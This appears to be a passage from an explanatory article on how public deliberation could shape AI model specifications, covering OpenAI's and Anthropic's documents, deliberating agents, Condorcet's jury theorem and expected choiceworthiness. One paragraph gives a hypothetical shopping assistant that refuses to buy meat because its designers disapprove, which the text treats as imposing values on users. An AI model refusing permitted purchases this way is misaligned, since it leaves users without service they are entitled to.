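OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully meet the new specification and that it is exploring training methods to help them absorb the principles, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). Forum organisers should therefore ask for test results that show whether the model follows a recommendation, even after the developer has adopted it.

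By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic's constitution puts more emphasis on character and virtue, while OpenAI's document consists of principles and rules of action. A forum's recommendations would probably fit more easily into OpenAI's format, because a vote on when an AI model should ask about purchases can become a rule. Participants' reasons might be more useful than vote percentages for deciding what kind of character the model should have.

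Kembery and colleagues' November 2026 guidance includes a taxonomy of model specifications, advice on writing and implementing them, and eight open problems. Researchers are also looking for ways to consult people more often. In the Google DeepMind study of agents that deliberate for their users, the agents closed 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction between giving opinions to a single AI system and taking part in person, and 82 percent of the gap in perceived fairness. Anthis and colleagues suggest that such agents could also consider private information that a company cannot share with the public. However, agents that spoke later had more influence on the result, so a company using them would have to ensure that the speaking order did not favour anyone.

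### Should the public decide?

Developers could instead ask moral philosophers and other experts to choose a model's values. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) compare this approach with asking the public in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*. They point out that Constitutional AI and training on human feedback can put values into a model whether those values come from the public or from experts. A technique labeled "collective" is democratic only if the public has real control over which values go in.

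The case for giving the public a say starts from the fact that reasonable people disagree about right and wrong, and about whether such questions have correct answers at all. A developer therefore cannot justify a rule by proving it true, but the rule may gain a political justification if everyone affected has a say in it.

Public involvement might also produce better rules. People often know their own interests better than experts do, and a group of experts may share a bias without noticing it. But people sometimes vote against their own interests, and supporters of public involvement have to show that it would avoid the experts' biases without adding others.

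Another argument uses Condorcet's jury theorem. If each voter has a 55 percent chance of choosing the correct option and all vote independently, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 84 percent of the time, and in a group of 1,001 more than 99 percent of the time. If each voter has a 45 percent chance, larger groups are more likely to be wrong. Steingrüber and Baum add that the theorem assumes there is a correct answer, and moral questions may not have one. The theorem could also apply to experts voting among themselves. Discussion also makes votes less independent, so a deliberative forum gains from the theorem only if it improves members' judgment enough to outweigh that loss.

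Steingrüber and Baum consider the argument from coercion more promising. If a shopping assistant refuses to buy meat because its designers disapprove, the designers impose their values on the user. Whether this amounts to coercion depends on the user's alternatives. A user who can easily buy the meat in person, or with another assistant, is no more coerced than a customer of a vegan supermarket. But if one assistant becomes the standard way to shop, the user may have no practical alternative.

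Competition between differently aligned models could therefore protect users even if experts wrote every specification, but it protects non-users less well. Someone applying for rent assistance cannot choose which AI system the county uses to assess the application, so they have a stronger claim to a say in its rules than a shopper who can switch assistants.

Critics also doubt that a public process can supply the missing justification. Organisers must choose how people deliberate and vote, and those choices depend on values that some participants may reject. The values everyone accepts may be a "lowest common normative denominator", too general to guide a model. The developer then has to add detail, which brings back the problem of imposing its own values. In Anthropic's experiment, for example, participants agreed on many broad principles but left the conflicts between them unresolved.

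Experts could reply with a rule called "maximise expected choiceworthiness". For each option, they multiply the probability of each moral view by how good the option is under that view, add the results, and choose the option with the highest total. Suppose experts give a 60 percent probability to a view that stresses convenience and 40 percent to one that stresses protection. On a scale of 0 to 10, asking about every purchase scores 2 under the first view and 9 under the second, while asking only about purchases above a limit scores 7 and 6. The totals are 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 9 = 4.8 for asking every time and 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 6 = 6.6 for the limit.

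The experts would choose the limit even though 58 percent of the forum wanted the agent to ask every time. They could defend the arithmetic, and the rule makes their assumptions easier to examine. But they would still have to explain where the probabilities came from and why the two views' ratings belong on the same scale, and a member of the majority could reasonably reject both explanations.

### Who makes the final choices?

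Public input can enter at several points, and a participant who controls one of them may have no influence over the next.

| | Who sets the options | Who turns the result into rules | Who approves the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Collective Constitutional AI** | Participants, after the researchers' moderation | Researchers, who choose the cut-off and reword statements | Researchers |
| **OpenAI's 2025 survey** | OpenAI, which selects prompts and responses | Researchers and a reasoning model | OpenAI's internal reviewers |
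| **Deliberative poll** | Organisers and their advisory committee | The developer | The developer |
| **Citizens' assembly** | Members, within the assigned question | Members draft recommendations, and the developer adapts them | The developer, unless it has promised to adopt them |

After a poll or an assembly, the developer normally makes the final decision. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI keeps this role under its revised framework and writes the Model Spec itself.

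Steingrüber and Baum favour combining expert and public input, at least for some uses of AI, with safeguards against monopolies and against models that all have the same values. One version divides the questions between experts and the public. In another, the public identifies the considerations that matter, and experts add missing ones or veto some. A veto gives experts considerable power, so a forum would need to know in advance when they may use it.

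For the shopping agent, the public could decide when the agent must ask the user for approval, and security specialists could decide how it verifies that the approval came from the user. The company would then draft the rule, explain any change it made for safety or technical reasons, and have the participants vote on the draft confidentially before training.
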